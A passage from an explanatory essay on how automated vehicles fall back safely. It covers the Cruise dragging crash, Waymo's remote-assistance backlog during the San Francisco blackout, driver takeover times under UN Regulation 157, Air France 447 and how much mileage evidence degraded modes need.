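Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by ordering full braking no later than the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It concluded that a human driver probably would have hit her too. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, when the rules of the road required it to slow down. Its software also did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her.

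The car's second movement was avoidable. The collision software used the last tracked position of the object to work out where the car had been hit. The lidars detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, the car tried to pull over to the edge of the outermost lane.

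The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped. The car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

The dragging ended because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction, entered a degraded state and stopped the car at once. The car's fault monitoring ended, only by accident, a danger that its perception had missed.

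### The flaw in the choice of fallback

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision because it gets the car out of traffic. The mistake was to choose between pulling over and staying put based on an estimate of where the struck person was. That estimate matters most when the person is under or against the car, because pulling over may drag them, but it is also least reliable then because the car's sensors have trouble seeing a person there.

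The two possible errors also differ greatly in the harm they can do. Staying put when the car could have moved blocks a city lane for some minutes, while moving when it should have stayed put may kill someone. Even a small chance that a person is underneath should therefore outweigh the benefit of a clear lane. Exponent reports that the software, when choosing its response, treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. It could therefore have followed a much simpler rule: after hitting something that may be a person, stay still until somebody has looked.

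Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known some sort of impact had happened and would not have driven on without investigating. A remote operator could have investigated, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the car moved again almost instantly, before remote staff had time to assess the scene.

Requiring a car to stay stopped after any collision would sometimes do harm. On a dark freeway, a car that stays stopped in its lane after hitting debris may cause a second crash. The right default probably depends on the road and on how reliably the software can identify what the car hit. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, there is a strong case for staying stopped.

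Rules about leaving an MRC would not clearly have prevented the second movement. The EU's rules, as Kröger and Brettin describe them, allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its MRC only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. But the Cruise car's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the car had not yet reached what its software classed as the proper MRC. To protect people in this situation, a rule would have to cover any stop after a collision, even one the software does not class as final.

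Kröger and Brettin also find that regulation barely covers what should happen after a successful stop. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, from flash ice to a passenger's misbehaviour. If the cause persists, the rules they reviewed don't specify how to remove the car, or when it may drive to a better place with reduced performance. This gap matters because the risk depends partly on how long the car stays stopped.

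### The recall and the end of Cruise

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video to officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept several of them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, though more than 100 employees knew of it before the meetings. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead. It did not interview the regulators, so its account mostly reflects the company's side.

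Cruise stopped its driverless fleet two days after the suspension and recalled the collision software in all 950 driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It also estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the company could easily have operated for years without seeing the flaw. To find it beforehand, engineers would have had to consider what the car would do if it misidentified where it was hit.

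NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because two of Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the agency closed its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

### The San Francisco blackout

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was. Two years later in the same city, Waymo's cars caused trouble by doing just that.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that confirmation requests spiked and formed a backlog.

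Waymo (2026) gave the utilities regulator a fuller timeline. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or recall them to depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam, so the total overstates how often a car was stuck at a dark signal.

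*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and seven incidents blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

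City staff compiled these figures from records they keep for other purposes. Busy staff probably left some incidents out, but the effect of the cars is also hard to separate from that of the blackout. The ambulance and fire cases are the strongest evidence because the dispatch records give times and places. The fire department received 58 percent more calls than on an average day, so the cars were blocking streets when emergency crews most needed to get through.

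### Why the queue failed suddenly

A system that works well every day can fail within minutes. As an invented example, suppose remote staff can clear 100 requests a minute and the fleet normally makes 40, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If requests double to 80, the staff are busier but still keep up, and passengers hardly notice. If requests reach 300 a minute, the backlog grows by 200 every minute.

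It can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Suppose the fleet has 800 cars and each one, while moving, needs an answer every 2 minutes 40 seconds. That gives the 300 requests a minute. The queue settles when the cars make requests only as fast as the staff can clear them:

800 cars ÷ (2 min 40 s driving + waiting time) = 100 requests a minute

The driving and waiting must add up to 8 minutes, so each car waits 5 minutes 20 seconds for every answer. At any moment, about 530 of the 800 cars are standing still.

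The example also suggests why suspending the service doesn't help immediately. The staff can keep up again only when the number of cars on the road falls to about 270. Until then, each car returning to the depot must still cross dark junctions and may need the staff's help at each one. On 20 December, most of the incidents reported to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Some presumably involved cars that had been stuck for a while, but cars returning to the depot also relied on the same overloaded staff.

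Real queues can behave worse than this. Stationary cars block other cars, including other robotaxis, which leads to more requests. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspected a problem of this kind even before Waymo had explained the jams. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. For example, staff may need to free one car first because it is blocking five others.

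### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo now marks the area of a blackout so that its cars treat dark signals there as part of the outage and request fewer confirmations. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

In the invented example, cutting requests from 300 a minute to 80 would remove the queue, so this fix could work very well in another blackout. The drawback is that the cars now cross more junctions without confirmation. The fix also covers only one cause of requests. A flood or an earthquake would lead the cars to send other kinds, and might cut off the mobile network that carries them.

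Critics think the problem is wider than dark traffic signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars after a natural disaster.

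Smith wants the definition of an MRC to include a minimum standard. ISO 23793-1 does not count a temporary stop within the ODD as a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a Waymo waiting in a junction for an answer may still formally be "driving". Smith says a car arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, if it pauses in live traffic where a human driver wouldn't. This would stop a company from treating a pause in a junction as part of normal driving.

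Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue to address in the current rulemaking. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that city supervisors questioned the reliance on remote staff at a hearing in March 2026, and that Waymo replied it can add more as demand rises. Waymo also apologised for the disruption and, according to the county transportation authority SFCTA, agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move stranded cars.

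The city's argument is stronger because extra staff help only if they start work before the queue forms, and in the example above it forms within a few minutes. The December failure also had a precedent in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

### Step-downs with a common cause

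The safety argument for a single car may treat a two-minute stop as harmless, and it usually is. If 800 cars each ask for help three times an hour, at unrelated moments, a company would expect 40 requests a minute, and chance alone would push that above 100 less than once in a million years. Staffing for 100 requests a minute would look extremely generous until something made all the cars ask at once. Multiplying the individual probabilities is falsely reassuring here, as it is for a controller and its backup that share a weakness, because the events are not independent.

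A blackout is one such cause, and bad weather, a faulty software update or a network outage could be others. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 cases from news reports and public records in which driverless vehicles stopped badly or mishandled people directing traffic. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024 several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, partly blocking traffic and a ramp. The Austin cars were following their safety procedure, and each might have done little harm if it had stopped alone.

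Tandon and colleagues mainly recommend making cars better at understanding people, such as a police officer waving them on. This would help in cases like one in Austin in 2026, when a single car reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a fatal shooting. It could also save remote staff some work, because a firefighter could move a car with a gesture instead of a phone call. It would help much less when ten cars have all lost the ability to drive. The collection includes only publicised incidents, so it can't show how common any of these problems is.

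Designers could also set limits for the whole fleet. A company might cap the number of cars in an area based on how many its staff could help at once if every car stopped. It could also have each car park on a side street after waiting for a set time, if the car can do so safely. Side streets fill up too, so someone would have to work out how many cars they can hold.

*Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) compares hard shoulders, emergency refuge lanes and separate "safe harbors" as places for automated vehicles to stop on highways. It estimates the capacity of refuge lanes from experiments and of safe harbors from calculations, and proposes dimensions for different types of road. Capacity matters because a refuge with room for three cars is enough for occasional breakdowns,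 but if twenty automated cars reach a fog bank within a few minutes, seventeen would have to stop in their lanes. Rebuilding roads is slow and expensive, so for now companies have to plan for the shoulders that exist.

### Who finds out about an unsafe stop?

Regulators can spot these patterns only if companies report them. SAE, the engineering body behind the levels of driving automation, commented on the draft UN rules in April 2026. Its *ADS* (2026) points out that the draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach an MRC, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic during the MRC. The draft also did not define an unsafe stopping place.

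Under such a rule, a company need not report a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station, because the car has reached its MRC, and the stop would count as a success in the statistics. Smith's distinction between the attainable and the expected MRC is one way to close this gap. The company would have to report a car that stopped in a junction if a working car could have reached the kerb, even if the junction was the safest place the faulty car could reach.

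California uses a more useful measure. It counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help, including when the car is merely waiting for an answer. Waymo objects that someone would have to review each stop by hand to tell whether the help was necessary. That is a fair objection to using the raw total as a safety score, but the total can still show that hundreds of cars stopped on the same evening.

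The public does not normally see these figures. Waymo released its blackout total voluntarily and still claims that its regular reports are confidential. SFMTA has asked the regulator to reject such claims and to disclose the number, length and location of stops. Without locations, a city can't tell how many of the 1,593 stops were near hospitals or fire stations.

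## When can a person be the fallback?

When a vehicle can't continue and stopping would be dangerous, it can hand control to a person. People can cope with situations that no designer foresaw, but they have to notice the request, work out what is happening, regain control and still have the skill for whatever comes next.

A driver can manage some of these steps and fail at others. For example, someone who has been reading email on a motorway might grab the wheel within two seconds of an alarm but not yet have seen that the lane ahead is closed.

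### How quickly do drivers take over?

Researchers mostly study handovers in driving simulators. For example, *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) tested 40 drivers who had to take over to avoid an obstacle. Each drove four times, in light or heavy traffic and with a time budget of 3 or 5 seconds. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point where the automation reaches its limit. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

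*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Some of this variation has known causes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

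A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, suggests that a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Alerts shortened takeover time by about 65 percent and head-up displays by about 15 percent, but shorter times were associated with harsher acceleration and less steady lane keeping. Urgency may explain part of this association, because an emergency makes drivers both react quickly and swerve.

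Drivers also need time to settle after they take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to stabilise.

Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lane. On average, one asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late.

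### Why the average is the wrong basis

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would fail a large share of drivers. The distribution is also skewed: most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape, with an average of 2.72 seconds and a median of about 2.3. The share of drivers who are too late is then:

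| Time budget | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the average) | 38% |
| 5 s | 9% |
| 7 s | 3% |
| 10 s | 0.7% |

The curve is invented, but some real drivers also respond too late. On this curve, if a fleet makes 100,000 requests a day, about 700 drivers would respond too late even with a ten-second budget.

Published averages probably understate how common slow drivers are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that a study's mean can hide individuals who took much longer. A driver who has had many uneventful commutes may well be slower than a volunteer expecting something to happen.

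A longer budget helps only up to a point. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets exceeded the average takeover time by about 6 seconds. The idea is sensible, but the prediction matters most for unusually slow drivers, and an error could leave them with too little time. The car also still needs a plan for a driver who doesn't respond.

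### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires such a plan for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without the driver having to watch the road. It entered into force in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection. The original version applied only to passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams.

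The current text of the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what happens when the system issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over.

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Warn the driver with a visual signal plus sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if moving, add vibration or another physical cue |
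| 10 s at the earliest | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |

During the manoeuvre the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It then stays stopped until someone drives it away, and the system remains off until the next engine start. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. Suppose the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². From 60 km/h it needs about 200 m, of which 167 m is covered before braking and 35 m while braking. From 130 km/h it needs about 520 m.

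Drivers do not always get ten seconds before a hazard. If a load falls off a lorry 50 m ahead, the car has to respond itself, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. It must also keep driving while control passes to the driver. Under the regulation, the driver is therefore the fallback for continuing the journey, but the car must avoid a crash until the driver takes over.

This is stricter than the usual definition of Level 3 automation. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 system may be unable to reach an MRC on its own in some situations, such as when there is no clear shoulder, and may then depend on its user.

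The car must also check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could be asleep for 45 seconds before the demand, and for at least ten more before the car begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself.

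In June 2022 the UN's vehicle regulators adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It took effect in January 2023. Above 60 km/h, a car qualifies only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it may be able to reach the shoulder instead of stopping in a fast lane.

Drivers can still interfere with a stop that the car would have completed safely. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) found across four studies that drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, and that this was the main reason they intervened. Giving them information about traffic in the next lane reduced the risk of collision in some circumstances. A car that stops in its lane may therefore need to show the driver why swerving onto the shoulder would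 be worse.

### Air France 447

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but the classic failure of a human fallback happened on an airliner. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, traces the crash to a brief loss of airspeed data.

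The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three readings. They could reject one that disagreed with the others, but if the remaining two also disagreed, the computers had no reliable speed. They also treated a fall in measured speed of more than 30 knots in one second as a fault.

In either case the computers switched from "normal law" to a degraded mode, "alternate 2 law". A control law is the set of rules that turns the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the aircraft.

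| Function | Normal law | Alternate 2 law |
|---|---|---|
| Raising or lowering the nose | The stick sets how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down | The same |
| Banking | The stick sets how fast the aircraft rolls | The stick moves the control surfaces directly |
| Stall protection | The computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back | A warning only |

A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilots could stall the aircraft by pulling back in alternate law, but not in normal law.

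At 2:10:05 a.m., the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The pilot flying made large movements to control the roll and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

The other pilot noticed the loss of airspeed data within 11 seconds, but neither pilot called for the procedure to handle it. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

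The original fault had cleared long before then. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the speed on the right-hand display for at most 61.

### The hardest task at the worst moment

The autopilot had flown the easy part of the trip and handed control to the pilots when flying became difficult. It was night, the air was turbulent, and the aircraft was near the upper limit of its performance. In those conditions, the wing's angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. The pilots had to fly by hand with an unfamiliar roll response, and neither had trained to fly manually at high altitude. They had practiced stalls at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting the warning.

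They also had to diagnose the fault with poor information. The computers had detected inconsistent speeds, but no message on the cockpit display identified this as the problem. The pilots saw only its consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change of control law. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

Even the stall warning became misleading. It cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle measurements as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by pulling up.

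The blocked probes disabled the automation and took away information that the pilots, its human backup, needed. A monitor and a controller that share a sensor have the same weakness. Still, the pilots had other instruments, and the recommended response was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust. BEA notes that alternate law would have kept the aircraft nearly level without any nose-up or nose-down input.

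The investigators also studied earlier losses of airspeed on similar aircraft, and their findings suggest that these pilots were not unusually bad. Almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and no crew seems to have applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed in cruise. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had considered the risk under control because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, but that did not show that crews would do what the safety argument assumed.

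A degraded mode that automatically held pitch and thrust for a minute might have prevented the accident. Its designers would have had to show that it was safe in a climb, in a turn and in turbulence, but a machine can hold an aircraft steady for a minute much more easily than two startled pilots can.

### Should automated driving fall back to assisted driving?

One way to make a handover easier is to give the person only part of the task. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an ADS fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In assisted driving, the car may steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The proposal came about six months before a UN forum approved the rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

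Keeping some automation on during a handover can make the transition gentler. Suppose heavy rain takes a car outside its ODD at 110 km/h. If lane keeping stays on, the driver can concentrate on the traffic during the eight to ten seconds it takes to settle into driving. The car may also need to stop less often in places where stopping is dangerous.

When a car switches from automated to assisted driving, the driver may not realise that anything has changed. The car may continue smoothly down the lane while the driver reads, with nobody watching for hazards. A switch to manual driving is easier to notice because the car soon goes wrong if nobody takes the wheel. For the systems it covers, Regulation 157 prohibits the car from automatically starting another function that continuously steers or controls speed when the automated system switches off. It allows only corrective steering help that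 fades away.

Assistance may also depend on the sensors that have just become unreliable. If fog causes the handover, a camera that can't see through it won't help much. Partial assistance can also be confusing, as it was on Air France 447, where the pilots had to handle pitch and roll under different rules.

Switching from automated driving to driver assistance seems reasonable if the car first confirms that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, and stops if it can't. The remaining assistance must also work in the conditions that caused the handover. Without those checks, an automatic switch would mainly shift responsibility to a driver who might not know they had it.

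### Drivers, remote advisers and remote drivers

The person can be outside the vehicle. A remote adviser answers a question or suggests a route while the car keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers and brakes over a network.

| Role | What has to work | How long the car can wait for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or pilot on board | The person's attention and skill, and the vehicle's controls | Seconds, unless the automation can keep going |
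| Remote adviser | The connection, enough staff, and the car's own driving | Minutes, if it has stopped somewhere safe |
| Remote driver | A continuous, fast connection and a good view of the road | Seconds, once the car is moving |

A person on board doesn't need a network connection, can look out of the window and can feel how the vehicle is moving. A remote operator sees mostly what the vehicle's sensors send, so mud on a camera may block the view for both the operator and the automated system. Remote operation also adds delay. If the video and commands together add half a second, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves about 4 m further before it responds.

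An adviser has the easiest job, because the car still handles steering and braking. But an adviser can't be the fallback in an emergency, since the car has to be safe while it waits for an answer. There can also be too few advisers, as in the San Francisco blackout. Remote drivers can do more, but as Brettin and colleagues argue, the car must still be able to stop safely if the connection fails.

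### When does a person deserve credit?

Safety engineers say that a safety case "takes credit" for a safeguard when its argument relies on that safeguard working. For a handover, a rough calculation is

dangerous failures per hour = handovers per hour × chance the person fails × chance the automatic stop then fails

Suppose a car requests a takeover once every 100 hours, and 0.7 percent of drivers respond too late. Without an automatic stop, a handover fails about once every 14,000 hours. If the car can stop itself safely in 999 of every 1,000 such cases, the driver and the stop both fail only about once every 14 million hours. In this example, the driver reduces failures by a factor of about 140, and the automatic stop reduces them by a further factor of 1,000.

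Even this is optimistic if the two failures have a common cause. Heavy rain might trigger the request, slow the driver's understanding of the scene and hide the shoulder from the car's sensors. The last two probabilities therefore have to be estimated under the conditions in which handovers happen. Drivers who respond promptly but do the wrong thing also count as failures.

Air France 447 and the takeover studies suggest that a safety case should rely on a person only if its authors can show that:

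1. The time budget covers slow responders and the time they need to settle, based on tests with ordinary users after long periods of uneventful automation.
2. The warning makes clear what has failed or what to do immediately.
3. The person has enough information that doesn't depend on whatever failed.
4. The person has recently practised the remaining task in the same control mode and in similar conditions, including when they didn't expect it.
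5. The vehicle stays stable while the person prepares, and can reach an acceptable MRC if they never respond.

An airline can meet the fourth condition with better simulator training, although BEA found no defined method for checking whether a training programme was adequate. A car company has much less control over its customers' skills. It can more easily simplify the driver's task and have the car stop if the driver doesn't do it. A system without an acceptable automatic stop would need much stronger evidence about its users, which may be impossible to get for private cars.

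The company also has to check these assumptions in service. It could record how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request, what they do in the ten seconds after responding, and how often they ignore a request. It could also decide beforehand which results would make it withdraw the feature. Counting crashes would be too slow. Before Air France 447 crashed, crews on other flights hadn't been using the procedure, which was a useful warning even though those flights ended safely.

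## How much evidence does a restricted mode need?

Serious crashes are so rare that a company can drive for years without learning from them how safe its cars are. A short calculation gives the distance it would need. Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a failure in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

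If the failure rate *p* is 3/*n* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is about 5 percent. So after *n* clean miles, either the failure rate is below 3/*n* or the car has had luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. Even a million clean miles can't rule out a rate of nearly three failures per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, works out what this means for road deaths. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million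 miles. The report concludes that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before the public starts using it.

### Has Waymo driven far enough?

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to RAND's figure. Reaching that figure would not be enough to pass RAND's test, which also allows no deaths in those miles and assumes that the car never changes.

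Waymo's record is more informative about outcomes that happen more often. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent. This implies about three crashes instead of 58, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

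But a total can hide differences between places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found a higher crash rate than for human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities. Waymo's own later figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there, so the earlier result may reflect a small number of miles or a different kind of crash.

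A clean record in a new city can prove little. Waymo lists no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. Confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore rests mostly on its record in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The human figures also exclude freeways, so the comparison has little bearing on the freeway driving that California has since stopped.

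Software updates cause a similar problem. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, which implies roughly 17 million miles a month in the spring. If the company changed its driving software once a month, each version would have only about 17 million miles of its own. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only support an upper limit on the version's fatality rate of about 16 times the human rate. Miles from earlier versions count only to the extent that someone can argue the new version is no worse. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

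### What a restriction changes

The simplest restriction is to drive less. Suppose a town will accept a 1 percent chance of a serious crash in a year of shuttle service. If the shuttles cover 100,000 miles a year, the crash rate has to be below one in 10 million miles, and showing that takes 30 million test miles without a serious crash. If they cover 10,000 miles a year, 3 million are enough. Either way, the operator needs 300 test miles for every mile of annual service, so shrinking the service doesn't make it practical to rely on testing alone. Driving less also doesn't make a shuttle any less likely to hit someone who steps in front of it.

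Driving slowly helps more, because it makes each crash less harmful. Suppose the aim is at most one death in 100 million miles. If one crash in 100 kills someone, the car can crash at most once in a million miles, which takes 3 million crash-free miles to show. If a lower speed means that only one crash in 1,000 is fatal, the car can crash ten times as often and the requirement falls to 300,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to justify the link between crashes and deaths for its own vehicle, because a heavy shuttle that drags a pedestrian can kill even at walking pace.

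A restriction can also remove the situations in which the car is worst. *CUBICS* (2026) models the chance of failure separately for each kind of situation instead of using one average. The overall rate is then

failure rate = sum over situations of (share of miles × failure rate in that situation)

For example, suppose work zones make up 2 percent of a car's miles and are 100 times as dangerous for it as other roads. They then account for about two-thirds of its failures. Avoiding them would cut the failure rate by about two-thirds, and the company would lose very little business.

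The calculation assumes that the car stays out of work zones. If it fails to recognise half of them, half of that risk remains, and perhaps more, since the work zones it misses may also be the ones it handles worst. Evidence for a restricted mode therefore has to show both that the car keeps to the restriction and that it drives safely within it.

### A risk budget for a degraded mode

A car spends little time in most degraded modes, so its designers can accept a higher accident rate there than in normal driving. The earlier calculation for stopped cars also gives a rough figure for the risk that such a mode adds:

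added risk per hour = entries per hour × hours per entry × accidents per hour in the mode

A mode that is safe enough for reaching the next exit may be far too dangerous for finishing a shift, because the risk it adds grows with the time the car spends in it. Suppose a car enters a mode once per 1,000 hours, stays in it for two minutes and has 0.0001 accidents per hour while there. The mode adds 0.001 × (2/60) × 0.0001, or about 3 accidents per billion hours of operation. If the car stays in the mode for eight hours each time instead, it adds 800 accidents per billion hours, which is 240 times as many.

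Time limits only work if someone enforces them. If one entry in 100 lasts eight hours because nobody comes to repair the car, the average time in the mode rises from 2 minutes to nearly 7, and the added risk more than triples.

The budget must also include accidents caused by the transition into the mode. If one transition in 10,000 causes an accident, transitions add 1 accident per 10 million hours, about 30 times as many as the two minutes spent in the mode. When a mode is brief, designers may therefore reduce risk more by making the transition safer than by improving the mode itself.

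Each number in the budget needs evidence. The entry rate is easy to measure, because a fleet of any size will soon record plenty of entries. The accident rate in the mode is much harder to establish. Showing that it is below 0.0001 an hour takes about 30,000 hours in the mode without an accident, and a fleet that spends two minutes there per 1,000 hours would have to operate for 900 million hours to collect them. Ordinary service won't provide that evidence, so the company has to put cars into the mode on purpose. For instance, it could switch off a lidar in 100 test cars and drive each for 300 hours with a safety driver, on the kinds of road and in the kinds of weather where the mode will be used.

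### How airlines fly with broken equipment

Aviation has used time-limited degraded operation for decades. An airliner has so many parts that something is often broken, and grounding it every time would be wasteful. The minimum equipment list specifies which items may be broken when the aircraft departs, and under what conditions. For example, an airliner with one of its two air-conditioning units broken may be allowed to fly only at lower altitudes.

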